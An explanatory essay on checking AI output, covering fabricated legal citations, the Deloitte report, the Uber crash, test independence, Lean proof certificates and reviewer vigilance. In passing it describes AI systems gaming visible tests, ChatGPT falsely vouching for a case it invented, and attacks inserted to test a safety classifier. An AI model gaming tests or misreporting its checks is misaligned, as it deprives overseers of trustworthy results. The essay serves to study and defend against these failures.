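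Schwartz did look up one of the decisions, *Varghese*, and could not find it. His testimony left it unclear whether he did this before the March filing or only in April, after the court had ordered the lawyers to produce the cases. In either case, he did not tell the court. The failed search was a sign that the case was fake, but he testified that he thought it might be unpublished or hard to access, because it never occurred to him that ChatGPT could have made it up. Reading the excerpt closely would also have raised doubts, since *Varghese* begins as a claim over a man's death and turns into one about an overbooked flight.

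He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that it was, and that he could find it on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. His first affidavit implied that this answer had misled him before he submitted the cases. In a later declaration, he said he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the case was fake. The judge counted the changing story as evidence of bad faith. The answer was worthless as a check in either version, because it came from the system that had invented the case.

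Within two weeks, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not locate most of the cases, and the court could not find them either. Schwartz and LoDuca kept defending the filing until 25 May. Judge Castel ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He added that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the error when Avianca first raised it.

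### A firm with a rule to verify everything

Unlike Mata's lawyers, Sullivan & Cromwell, a prominent Wall Street firm, could not say that it knew little about ChatGPT. The firm required its lawyers to complete two training modules before using generative AI, and it tracked completion. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* reports that the lawyers were trained to "trust nothing and verify everything", and that failing to verify AI output broke the firm's policy.

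On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. The motion misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed legal authorities and cited a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek. Opposing lawyers from Boies Schiller Flexner pointed out the errors to the court. *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that a senior partner apologised to the judge on 18 April. He acknowledged that the firm's lawyers had not followed its policy. *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (Mukunda, 2026) notes that a second review had also failed.

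The firm's records showed who had completed the training, but not whether anyone had opened the sources cited in a particular motion. The second review should have caught what the first missed. A second reader who assumes the author followed the policy has less reason to open each source, although that may not have happened here.

In both cases, the opposing lawyers found the errors. They had a strong incentive to look, since a bad citation weakens the other side's case, and they started from the cited sources instead of the draft.

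### A book that a specialist had never heard of

In December 2024 an Australian government department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the automated penalties in the country's welfare system, including whether the computer code matched the law. Deloitte's 237-page report, dated 4 July 2025, cited books and articles that do not exist. It also quoted a federal judge, but the order it cited does not contain the quotation.

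In a letter to Australia's finance department, Deloitte (2025) said that staff had used two AI tools near the end of the project. They gave the tools a summary of the court case to shorten, and a list of sources and draft citations to "complete and format". A model asked to complete a citation can fill in missing details with plausible but invented ones, though the task may have seemed clerical and low-risk.

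Deloitte wrote that its staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but not all. Six weeks later Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department that had hired it and said that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both statements can be true if the staff did a lighter review than the firm's rules required. But the first suggests redesigning the review, since staff carried it out and still missed errors, while the second suggests enforcing the existing rules.

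Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released show that the department had also checked the footnotes. Three days before the date on the final report, an official sent Deloitte 12 corrections to a draft, nine for broken links and three for page numbers. If that draft already cited the invented books, this check could not have found them, because their citations had no links to test.

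Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the problem when he saw that the report cited a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at his university, on a subject outside her field. He told the Associated Press (2025) that either AI had invented the book or it was "the world's best kept secret". He found up to 20 errors in the report and alerted the media. Rudge could spot the first error without searching a database because he knew Crawford's work, but a general reader would have had no obvious reason to doubt the footnote.

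When a journalist asked about the references on 22 August, Deloitte assured the department that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the journalist asked about the invented quotation. Deloitte eventually rewrote its summary of the court case, which was in the main text.

The report had cited one invented book in six footnotes, each with page numbers. In its first list of corrections, Deloitte proposed replacing all six citations with the same real book chapter, without page numbers. Readers still would not have been able to tell which passage supported each claim. Rudge said Deloitte had used his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy" without reading it.

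The department then checked each reference and marked it as accurate or in need of review. Rishniw (2025), the official in charge, complained that Deloitte had never told the department that AI was the cause of the errors, and asked the firm to return the final instalment of A$97,587. Deloitte agreed to repay it, a little over a fifth of the price of about A$440,000. The firm maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations, and the department left the recommendations unchanged. In December the finance department was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved government suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

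### A test driver looking down

A person supervising a moving machine may have only seconds to catch an error, while lawyers and consultants can take time to check a document. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was using to test an automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake.

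The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. It kept switching her label between vehicle, bicycle and other, and each time it disregarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold off braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard if that could no longer prevent the crash, so avoiding the crash then depended on the operator.

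A camera in the car showed that she had spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down again six seconds before impact and looked up with about one second left. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash.

The NTSB called the operator's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's test cars had travelled it about 50,000 times. Complacency after such a long good record is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The system had disengaged about 19 minutes before the crash and she had taken over, so she had a recent reminder that she might have to intervene. Streaming a show was also a deliberate breach of Uber's ban on phones. The NTSB based its finding on earlier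 research and her behaviour during this trip. That evidence cannot show whether her attention had declined over the 73 trips or had been poor from the start.

Uber could have discovered the problem earlier. It had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Nobody had reported this operator, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her recordings. The reviews that did take place caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year, so Uber had evidence that the problem went beyond one person. About five months before the crash, Uber had also begun sending out cars with one operator instead of two.

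The car, a Volvo, had another safeguard, its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever the test system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere. When Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movements, its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. Still, a separately designed system had a good chance of catching an error that Uber's system and the operator both missed.

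Before Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it changed its radar frequency so that both systems could run together. It also put a second operator back in the car and installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds.

### Outages with a disputed cause

The NTSB had video, vehicle data and phone records, but outsiders usually have much less evidence when a company's software fails. In early March 2026, faults lasting almost six hours prevented customers from buying on Amazon's website and app, according to heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon*. The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for an internal meeting about a "trend of incidents". Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that the note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. That reference was removed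 before the meeting, according to Fortune (2026), which cites the Financial Times, which saw both versions.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents discussed at the meeting involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers working with AI.

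Amazon says this incident was "unrelated to AI" and blames systems that let a user's error spread too widely. But it also says the engineer acted on bad advice from an AI tool. The advice may explain why the engineer made the mistake, and the weak safeguards may explain why it did so much damage. If Amazon's account is right, the incident also shows a limit of grounding, because the AI based its advice on an outside source that was out of date. Amazon does not say whether anyone reviewed the engineer's change.

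People who study incidents through databases could easily miss this dispute. In the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) presents AI-assisted code as the established cause and blames inadequate review. It also lists Amazon's cloud service among the affected systems, which Amazon denies. The summary is labeled as written by AI.

In February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Palantir, whose Maven system helped the US military strike targets during the war, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so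 it is not possible to say what the AI produced or how anyone checked it.

### What a count of court cases leaves out

Courts provide the largest public collection of such failures. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. On 10 October 2026 the database listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal technology company. The earlier totals below come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) and from Mukunda.

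| Date | Cases listed | Added per day since previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | – |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 23 April 2026 | 1,333 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The total has grown almost fifteenfold in 16 months, but the pace of additions has been steady since the end of 2025. Neither figure is an error rate. Charlotin warns in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not track every fake citation or every use of AI in court filings. It omits fabrications that nobody noticed or that no court addressed in a decision, and it does not count AI-assisted filings that were sound.

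The number of decisions can therefore rise even as lawyers become more careful. Suppose lawyers use AI in 100,000 filings a year, 1% of those filings contain an invented case, and courts identify a fifth of the errors, producing 200 decisions. If filings then triple, the error rate halves, and courts identify two-fifths of the errors, the number of decisions rises to 600.

eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth, because it should also have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024. That is a fair point, but a weak one, since courts and opposing lawyers have little reason to reread filings in disputes that are already over.

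Finding an error in AI-assisted work does not prove that the AI introduced it. The Australian department's check of Deloitte's references found two authors with their first names swapped and a Senate report credited to the wrong committee, which are mistakes people also make without AI. Deloitte's admission is much stronger evidence about the invented references than the errors alone.

A single well-documented incident can still show how a check fails. Schwartz's search shows that a person can get the right result from an outside source and disregard it, and Sullivan & Cromwell's motion shows that errors can get past both a strict policy and a second review. Neither case shows how often such failures happen. The firm's policy may have kept invented citations out of many other filings, which would never appear in Charlotin's database. To judge the policy, someone would have to check a random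 sample of the firm's filings.

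## Independent tests and checks against outside sources

When Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether a case it had supplied was real, he was using the system to check itself. A software test can have the same weakness. A test's independence depends on who wrote it, what they worked from, and whether the author of the code could see the test.

### Where a test comes from

In the refund experiment, the coding agent's function for a club's accounts gave a fully refunded member a total of $50 instead of zero. If the same agent also writes a test for a refunded charge, it may set the expected answer to $50 because it has misread the rule. Anyone who copies the expected answer from the function's output will make the same mistake, but someone who has read only the club's rules will expect zero.

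The information a tester works from therefore often matters more than who the tester is. If the original error was a slip, the same AI might write the right test in a new session where it sees the rules but not the code. If the AI tends to misread that rule, the test needs a different author.

An AI that can see the tests can make them pass without solving the task. Suppose the task is to subtract refunds from charges. If the only test has a $50 charge and a $20 refund, code that always returns 30 will pass. This code would fail a *hidden test*, one that the AI writing the code cannot see, with a $70 charge and a $15 refund. Hidden tests become less useful each time the AI learns whether it passed and tries again. If each wrong attempt has a 5% chance of passing by luck, 20 such attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one pass. A tester can guard against this by saving some tests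 for a single run at the end.

### Generated inputs, broken code and reference programs

*Property-based testing* checks a rule, like those applied earlier to the median function, on many computer-generated inputs. For the club's accounts, one rule is that adding a refund should lower the total by the refund's amount. The computer makes up thousands of accounts, adds a refund to each and compares the totals before and after. The faulty function fails on the first account.

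The generated inputs have to include the difficult cases. The hardest defect in the same experiment was in a function that wrongly merged classes running back to back. A generator that picks start and end times at random, to the minute, will seldom produce a class that starts exactly when another ends, so the tester has to tell it to produce some.

*Mutation testing* checks the tests. A tool makes small deliberate changes to the code, such as deleting the line that subtracts refunds, and reruns the tests after each one. If the tests still pass without that line, they don't check that refunds are subtracted. If the tests fail for 14 of 20 such changes, they score 70%. The score can understate the tests' quality, because some changes don't affect any result.

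A high score does not show that the tests expect the right answers. Suppose a test was based on the faulty accounts function and therefore expects $50 for the refunded member. A change that happened to correct the function would make the test fail, and the tool would count that failure as a success for the test.

The tester can also compare the new code with a *reference program* that already does the same job. If the club has an older accounts program, the tester can run both on last year's records and investigate every difference. A difference shows that at least one program is wrong, but not which one. Agreement is weak evidence that the new code is correct if the AI translated it from the old program, since the AI may have copied the old faults.

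### A compiler that agents built against GCC

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes a much larger project that relied on a reference program. Carlini had 16 Claude agents write a compiler for the programming language C, with no person supervising each step. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions that a processor can run. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. Their compiler can build a version of Linux that starts up on three types of processor.

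Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. He warns that the test system must be "nearly perfect", or the agents will solve the wrong problem. He used existing compiler test suites, so the expected answers did not depend on Claude's understanding of C. However, the agents could see the tests, and each picked a failing one to work on. The finished compiler passes 99% of most test suites, but this is weaker evidence of how it would handle new programs than the same score on hidden tests would be. It builds many software projects but not all.

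Compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was harder to divide among the agents. A test suite has hundreds of separate tests, but compiling the kernel is a single task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. His program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the problem was not in Claude's share of the files. If it failed, the program could recompile some of that share with GCC to narrow the search. This let each agent work on a different bug. Finding pairs of files that worked separately but failed together took another technique.

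This method requires only a working kernel, so the two compilers don't have to produce identical instructions. But a working kernel can still contain a wrongly compiled file if the trial never uses the affected part.

The finished compiler still depends on GCC. Starting Linux on an x86 processor, the type in most PCs, requires code no larger than 32 kilobytes, and Claude's version was over 60. The compiler therefore calls GCC for that step, which Carlini describes as cheating. The demonstration video also used GCC's tools to turn the compiler's output into a finished program. Carlini discloses both uses of GCC, but someone who only watched Linux start would not know about them. Running the test on a computer without GCC would reveal the dependence.

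Claude's compiler also had weaknesses that tests of correct output don't measure. Programs built with it run more slowly than programs built with GCC, even with GCC's optimizations turned off. Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to block changes that did this. Tests also don't measure the quality of the code's design, but a person can judge it by reading the code. The compiler expert Chris Lattner did this and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026). Carlini was uneasy about programmers releasing software they have never personally verified, because it is easy to assume the work is finished when the tests pass.

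### A proof that no amount of testing could replace

Some claims can't be settled by any set of tests. One was the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns *polytopes*, shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the number of edges on the shortest route between its two most distant corners. Warren Hirsch conjectured in 1957 that the diameter is never more than the number of sides minus the number of dimensions. A cube has six sides and three dimensions, so its limit is three, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. Francisco Santos found a counterexample to Hirsch's conjecture in 2010.

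The polynomial version allowed larger diameters, but held that some polynomial in the two numbers is always an upper limit (Kalai, 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*). On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a disproof by an AI, which constructs polytopes whose diameters eventually exceed any polynomial. Measuring the diameters of individual polytopes could never establish this, because there are infinitely many polynomials to rule out.

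The disproof came with code for Lean, a *proof checker*. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the basic rules of logic, which normally takes a computer. Lean's central program, the *kernel*, does this checking. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Lean certificates cover the disproof and its main bounds. Huiberts, who works on this area of mathematics, wrote in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that she had not looked at the proof but believed the result because of the certificate. Her trust is reasonable because the kernel's check does not depend on how persuasive the written argument is.

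According to *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement someone intended. The simplest sign of success, a pair of blue ticks in the editor, can appear even when the proof relies on an unfinished result elsewhere. A separate command reveals such gaps by listing every assumption behind a theorem.

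The manual puts AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed in the same category as deliberately misleading ones. For these it recommends a tool named comparator. Someone the user trusts writes a file that states the theorem without proving it, so the AI doesn't control what has to be proved. The AI supplies its proof separately. Comparator checks that the statement the AI proved matches the trusted one, including every definition behind it, and that the proof uses only permitted assumptions. It can also run the proof through several kernels written by different people.

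Even this arrangement has failed. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a fault that let a malicious program get a false statement accepted, with or without comparator. According to *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026), an outside kernel named nanoda did not have this fault but had recently had a different one, and a single proof could exploit both. Kernels with different faults protect well against accidents, but less well against a person or AI searching for a way past each of them.

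### Confirming that the formal statement is the right one

A disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture has to show that *every* polynomial is too small for some polytope. A careless translation into Lean might require only that *some* polynomial be too small. An ordinary cube would prove that statement, because its diameter of 3 is larger than the constant polynomial 1. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the proof would have no bearing on the conjecture.

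The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives another example in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but his two-line version in Lean allows zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean will accept the statement but never a proof of it, so anyone who tried to prove it would discover the mistake. Statements that are too easy to prove are more dangerous because Lean will accept their proofs.

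A Lean expert can spot the error in a two-line statement, but some statements are far longer. The AI company Axiom formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had met nobody who had carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude, that runs to about 17 million lines. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the Lean community took one day to certify that the code proves the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Experts check Mathlib's contents, and the statement was not written for this proof. If the computer can handle a proof, the proof's length matters much less to the person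 checking it than the length and origin of the statement.

A paper can also make more claims than its Lean code proves. In December 2026, OpenAI released six papers on four-dimensional spheres. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. One counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the papers also state that there are infinitely many, and the Lean proof does not cover that claim.

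The method in the paper may also differ from the method in the code. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Such a mismatch doesn't make the theorem false, since Lean checked a complete proof of its own, but it means the Lean check isn't evidence that the written argument is sound. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, considers mistakes in the statement serious and differences in the argument less so, according to *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (Cole, 2026). That is the right priority for someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true, but not for someone who plans to reuse the paper's method.

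In *Paper2Lean* (2026), an AI system translated 20 research papers on optimisation into Lean. All 20 translations compiled with no gaps in the proofs, but experts found that 21 of the 494 items, about one per paper, were not faithful to the originals.

AI can help compare statements with their sources, but it isn't yet reliable enough to do this alone. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 197 pairs of statements, 110 of them mismatched. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7% correctly and got about 34 wrong. Its true accuracy could be lower, because another OpenAI model supplied the first version of the answer key and people reviewed only the cases that model was unsure about. If the two models share a misunderstanding, the benchmark will score the shared mistake as correct.

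### Tracing the claims in a research summary

Most research summaries can't be checked by a program like Lean, so a reviewer has to compare them with their sources by hand. One workable procedure has five steps.

1. Split the summary into claims that could each be true or false separately.
2. Open the source cited for each claim. If it reports someone else's finding, open the original.
3. Find the passage that supports the claim and compare the wording, especially numbers and words such as "all" or "some".
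4. Check when the source was written, what it counted and which cases it covered.
5. Look for a second source whose author found out independently.

Suppose an AI cites Cole's article for these two sentences: "In October 2026 OpenAI released about 700 mathematics papers with proofs checked in Lean. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard later found 38 errors in them." They contain at least three claims.

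| Claim in the summary | What the sources support |
|---|---|
| OpenAI released about 700 papers in October | Correct. Buzzard gives the exact number as 722 |
| The proofs were checked in Lean | Only partly. About 45% of the papers came with any Lean code |
| Buzzard found 38 errors | Wrong. In about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem |

Cole's article already casts doubt on the second claim, because it describes code meant to help verify "some of the results". It reports the 38 cases as mismatches between papers and code. Only Buzzard's post for the Xena Project explains that these were 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, that the code sometimes proves an intermediate result instead, and that OpenAI never said otherwise. Real errors turned up elsewhere, including a sign error that led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code.

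Buzzard wrote on 12 November about the October release, so his count can't apply to the Hirsch disproof, which came out 12 days later. His figures also don't seem to match, since 45% of 722 is about 325, not 290. He may be counting papers in one place and theorems in the other, so the reviewer should keep his units and not calculate a new percentage from both.

For the fifth step, Cole's article is not an independent source for the number 38, because it repeats Buzzard's count. Qiu and colleagues describe one mismatch in OpenAI's collection, where the paper requires a two-dimensional object and the Lean version omits that requirement. OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its documentation. This confirms that such mismatches exist, but confirming the number would require comparing the papers with the code again.

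OpenAI released 722 papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. By Buzzard's count, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems did not state the main result.

### Sources that share an origin

A second source adds little if it took the fact from the first, just as a second checker adds little if it misses the same errors. In reports on the Hirsch disproof, Huiberts, a specialist, gave the number of dimensions of the smallest polytope in the construction as 10 to the power of 10¹⁹, but warned that "the robot" had told her so. Faisal, a journalist, repeated the number as something Huiberts had pointed out and didn't mention that it came from an AI. The number may well be right, but the two pages count as one source, and a reader would have to check it in OpenAI's paper.

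Reviewers can often detect copying when sources share an identical rounded figure, an unusual phrase or a mistake. It also helps to ask whether each author counted, measured or witnessed something firsthand, or only read about it. AI-written pages make both checks harder because a model can reword a claim until no trace of the original remains, and it may leave out where the claim came from.

Sources can also seem to contradict each other when both are right. Torres, summarising an article in Quanta Magazine, describes OpenAI's October release as 377 results, while Buzzard counts 722 papers. Several papers may contribute to one result. A reviewer who treated the difference as an error, or averaged the two figures, would introduce a mistake.

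Even an original source can be wrong, as Amazon's outdated wiki was, and then only independent evidence can expose the error. Finding such evidence for every sentence of a summary is a lot of work, so it makes sense to reserve the fifth step for the claims that a decision depends on.

### What an AI checker should report

Lean's manual offers a good model for reporting a check. For each level of checking, it explains how to repeat the check, what a pass means, what the user still has to trust and which mistakes the check would catch. Even for the strictest level, it lists the assumptions that remain.

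An AI checker can report on ordinary work in the same way. In a useful report on the club's accounts function, the checker would give the command that ran the tests and the result, and say that it wrote 12 tests from the club's rules without using the function's output. It might add that no test covered accounts in two currencies. For the research summary, it would list the pages it opened, quote the passage behind each claim and note that it had not opened OpenAI's papers. With these details, which a bare "No problems found" leaves out, a reviewer could spend ten minutes on the gaps instead of repeating the whole check.

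The report should keep the checker's opinions separate from results that another program produced. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes a tool that does this. An AI model judges whether a Lean statement matches the paper being checked, and Lean determines whether the statement has a proof. If the model makes a mistake, the tool may mislabel a statement as faithful, but it cannot present an unproved result as proved. For code, the report should take test results directly from the system that ran the tests, because an AI's account of its checks may not match what it did.

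The full record should be available, but only part of it belongs in the report. Carlini had his tests print a few lines and save the rest to a file, because long output got in the agents' way. Human reviewers also have limited attention, and they can miss the one line about what the checker skipped when it appears in a page of successful checks.

That line is also the hardest to get right. A checker can list a source it failed to open or a test it had no time to run, but it can't list a requirement it overlooked. If it misread the club's rules to mean that refunds don't count, it would mistakenly report that it had tested every rule.

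## Measures meant to keep reviewers checking

Even a good report from a checker is useless if the reviewer doesn't read it. Researchers and companies have tried or proposed several ways to keep people checking when errors are rare. Most of the evidence comes from airport security and experiments on decision-making, and little comes from programming.

### False threats in airport baggage

Many airports use *threat image projection*, in which an X-ray system adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When the security officer reports the threat, the system reveals that it was false. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that this makes threats seem less rare and gives officers feedback they would otherwise almost never get. It also gives officers a score, and under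 EU rules, officers at many airports who catch too few false threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

Officers at the European airport in the study caught 88% of the false threats, but some looked fake. Fifty-one officers rated 600 of the images and judged that 34% had a badly placed threat or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. An officer who learns to spot the fakes can score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

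Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that an earlier study found better detection at airports using the system than at others. Those airports may have differed in other ways, and the performance data are classified, so Becker and colleagues tested the idea in the laboratory. In one experiment, students searched for a T or an O among similar letters, and each target appeared in one display in ten. Adding 50 displays that always contained a target raised detection in the ordinary displays from 68.7% to 74.4%. False alarms did not increase, but the task was so easy that there were hardly any.

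The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. Four-fifths of the planted targets were the same letter, and detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. In another experiment, detection of a letter that the researchers never planted did not improve. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at items resembling the letter they had seen most often but did not inspect more of the display, which may explain these results. A programmer who keeps meeting planted arithmetic errors might likewise get better at finding those errors but not security flaws.

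Planting errors also takes up reviewers' time. The students searched 50 extra displays for every 150 ordinary ones, and took about 5% longer to decide that a display contained no target.

Researchers have planted errors in AI-written code and text to measure how many of them people miss, but there seems to be no published trial of planting errors routinely to keep reviewers alert. Such a trial would face problems that airports don't. A planted bug could reach customers if nobody removed it before the merge, whereas a false gun never gets onto a plane. Reviewers might also blame the AI for the planted errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI that made mistakes in 10%, 30% or 50% of its diagrams, and those who saw more mistakes used it less. Telling reviewers about each planted error immediately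 should limit this problem, and feedback did not reduce the benefit in Becker and colleagues' experiment.

Scoring individual reviewers would require many planted errors. A reviewer who catches 44 of 50 scores 88%, but their true rate could be anywhere from about 76% to 94%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling results over time and using a large, representative library of threats.

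Automated checkers are easier to test this way than people, who can get tired or resent the extra work. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to test the classifier that approves its agent's commands. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Those figures include attacks Anthropic had studied, but in a set Anthropic never saw, the classifier also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed.

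### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A *cognitive forcing function* is a design that makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three in *To Trust or to Think*. The first made people give their own answer, then showed them the AI's suggestion and let them change their answer. The second showed the suggestion only on request, and the third made people wait 30 seconds for it. Other participants either saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately or had no AI.

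The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
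| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| "The system was complex", out of 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing people to think made them less likely to follow bad advice, but when the AI was wrong they still did much worse than people without AI. Their overall accuracy hardly changed. These averages imply that their accuracy fell by about five points when the AI was right, perhaps because they rejected some good advice. That drop could be due to chance. If it is real, forcing people to think would work better with a fairly unreliable AI than with a very reliable one. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the same effects would lower overall accuracy by almost four points.

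The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than waiting. Waiting added 30 seconds to each decision, in a study where 26 decisions and the questionnaires took 15 minutes on average. Participants found the forcing designs more complex but did not like them significantly less overall. People who enjoy demanding thought did like them less, even though they benefited at least as much as everyone else.

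In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked participants to judge from witness statements whether defendants were guilty, and showed them an AI's assessment either before or after they judged. Wrong assessments reduced accuracy more when participants saw them first. The researchers modelled the task on RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its rating before they confirm or change it, and they disagree only 3.2% of the time. Only about two in ten of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures do not show that officials accept many wrong ratings, because most of their agreement may concern low-risk prisoners, but seeing the rating first makes it easier to accept a wrong one.

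Judging first can also make people ignore good advice. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which few participants changed their prediction after seeing a computer program's estimate. The participants knew that the program was right only 68% of the time, so they may have had good reason to keep their own predictions.

Forcing people to think has not always worked. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing whether psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three designs meant to force thinking failed to reduce the AI's influence. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people an AI's plans and drafts for office writing tasks, three out of five with a planted error. After a first look, some participants had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions,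 some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. The assumptions group accepted fewer faulty drafts than the "what if" group, but no group did significantly better than people who had no prompt. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so a company that chose a safeguard by asking its users could pick the less effective one.

Before looking at the AI's code, a reviewer could write down the right answer for a few inputs, such as what a fully refunded club member should owe. Reviewers can't be expected to write the whole program first, but this would take a few minutes and also produce an independent test. The method needs its own trial, since judging a meal or a defendant is very different from reviewing code.

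### Rotation, streak audits and deep checks

Yu and colleagues found that reviewers on GitHub approved more of agents' work as they gained experience with it. They suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too much of the agents' work, adding a second inspection when someone approves many changes in a row, and giving reviewers a dashboard that shows their approval rate alongside later defects. These proposals are untested. Thoroughly checking a random sample of work is a sound way to measure errors, but there seems to be no trial of whether it keeps reviewers attentive.

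Rotating reviewers spreads the work but doesn't reduce it. If ten people share 1,000 changes equally, each still reviews 100. Rotation could help if reviewers recover their alertness during a break, but Depierre found no research on how long recovery takes, even after a single hour of intensive review. The new reviewer also may not know that part of the software.

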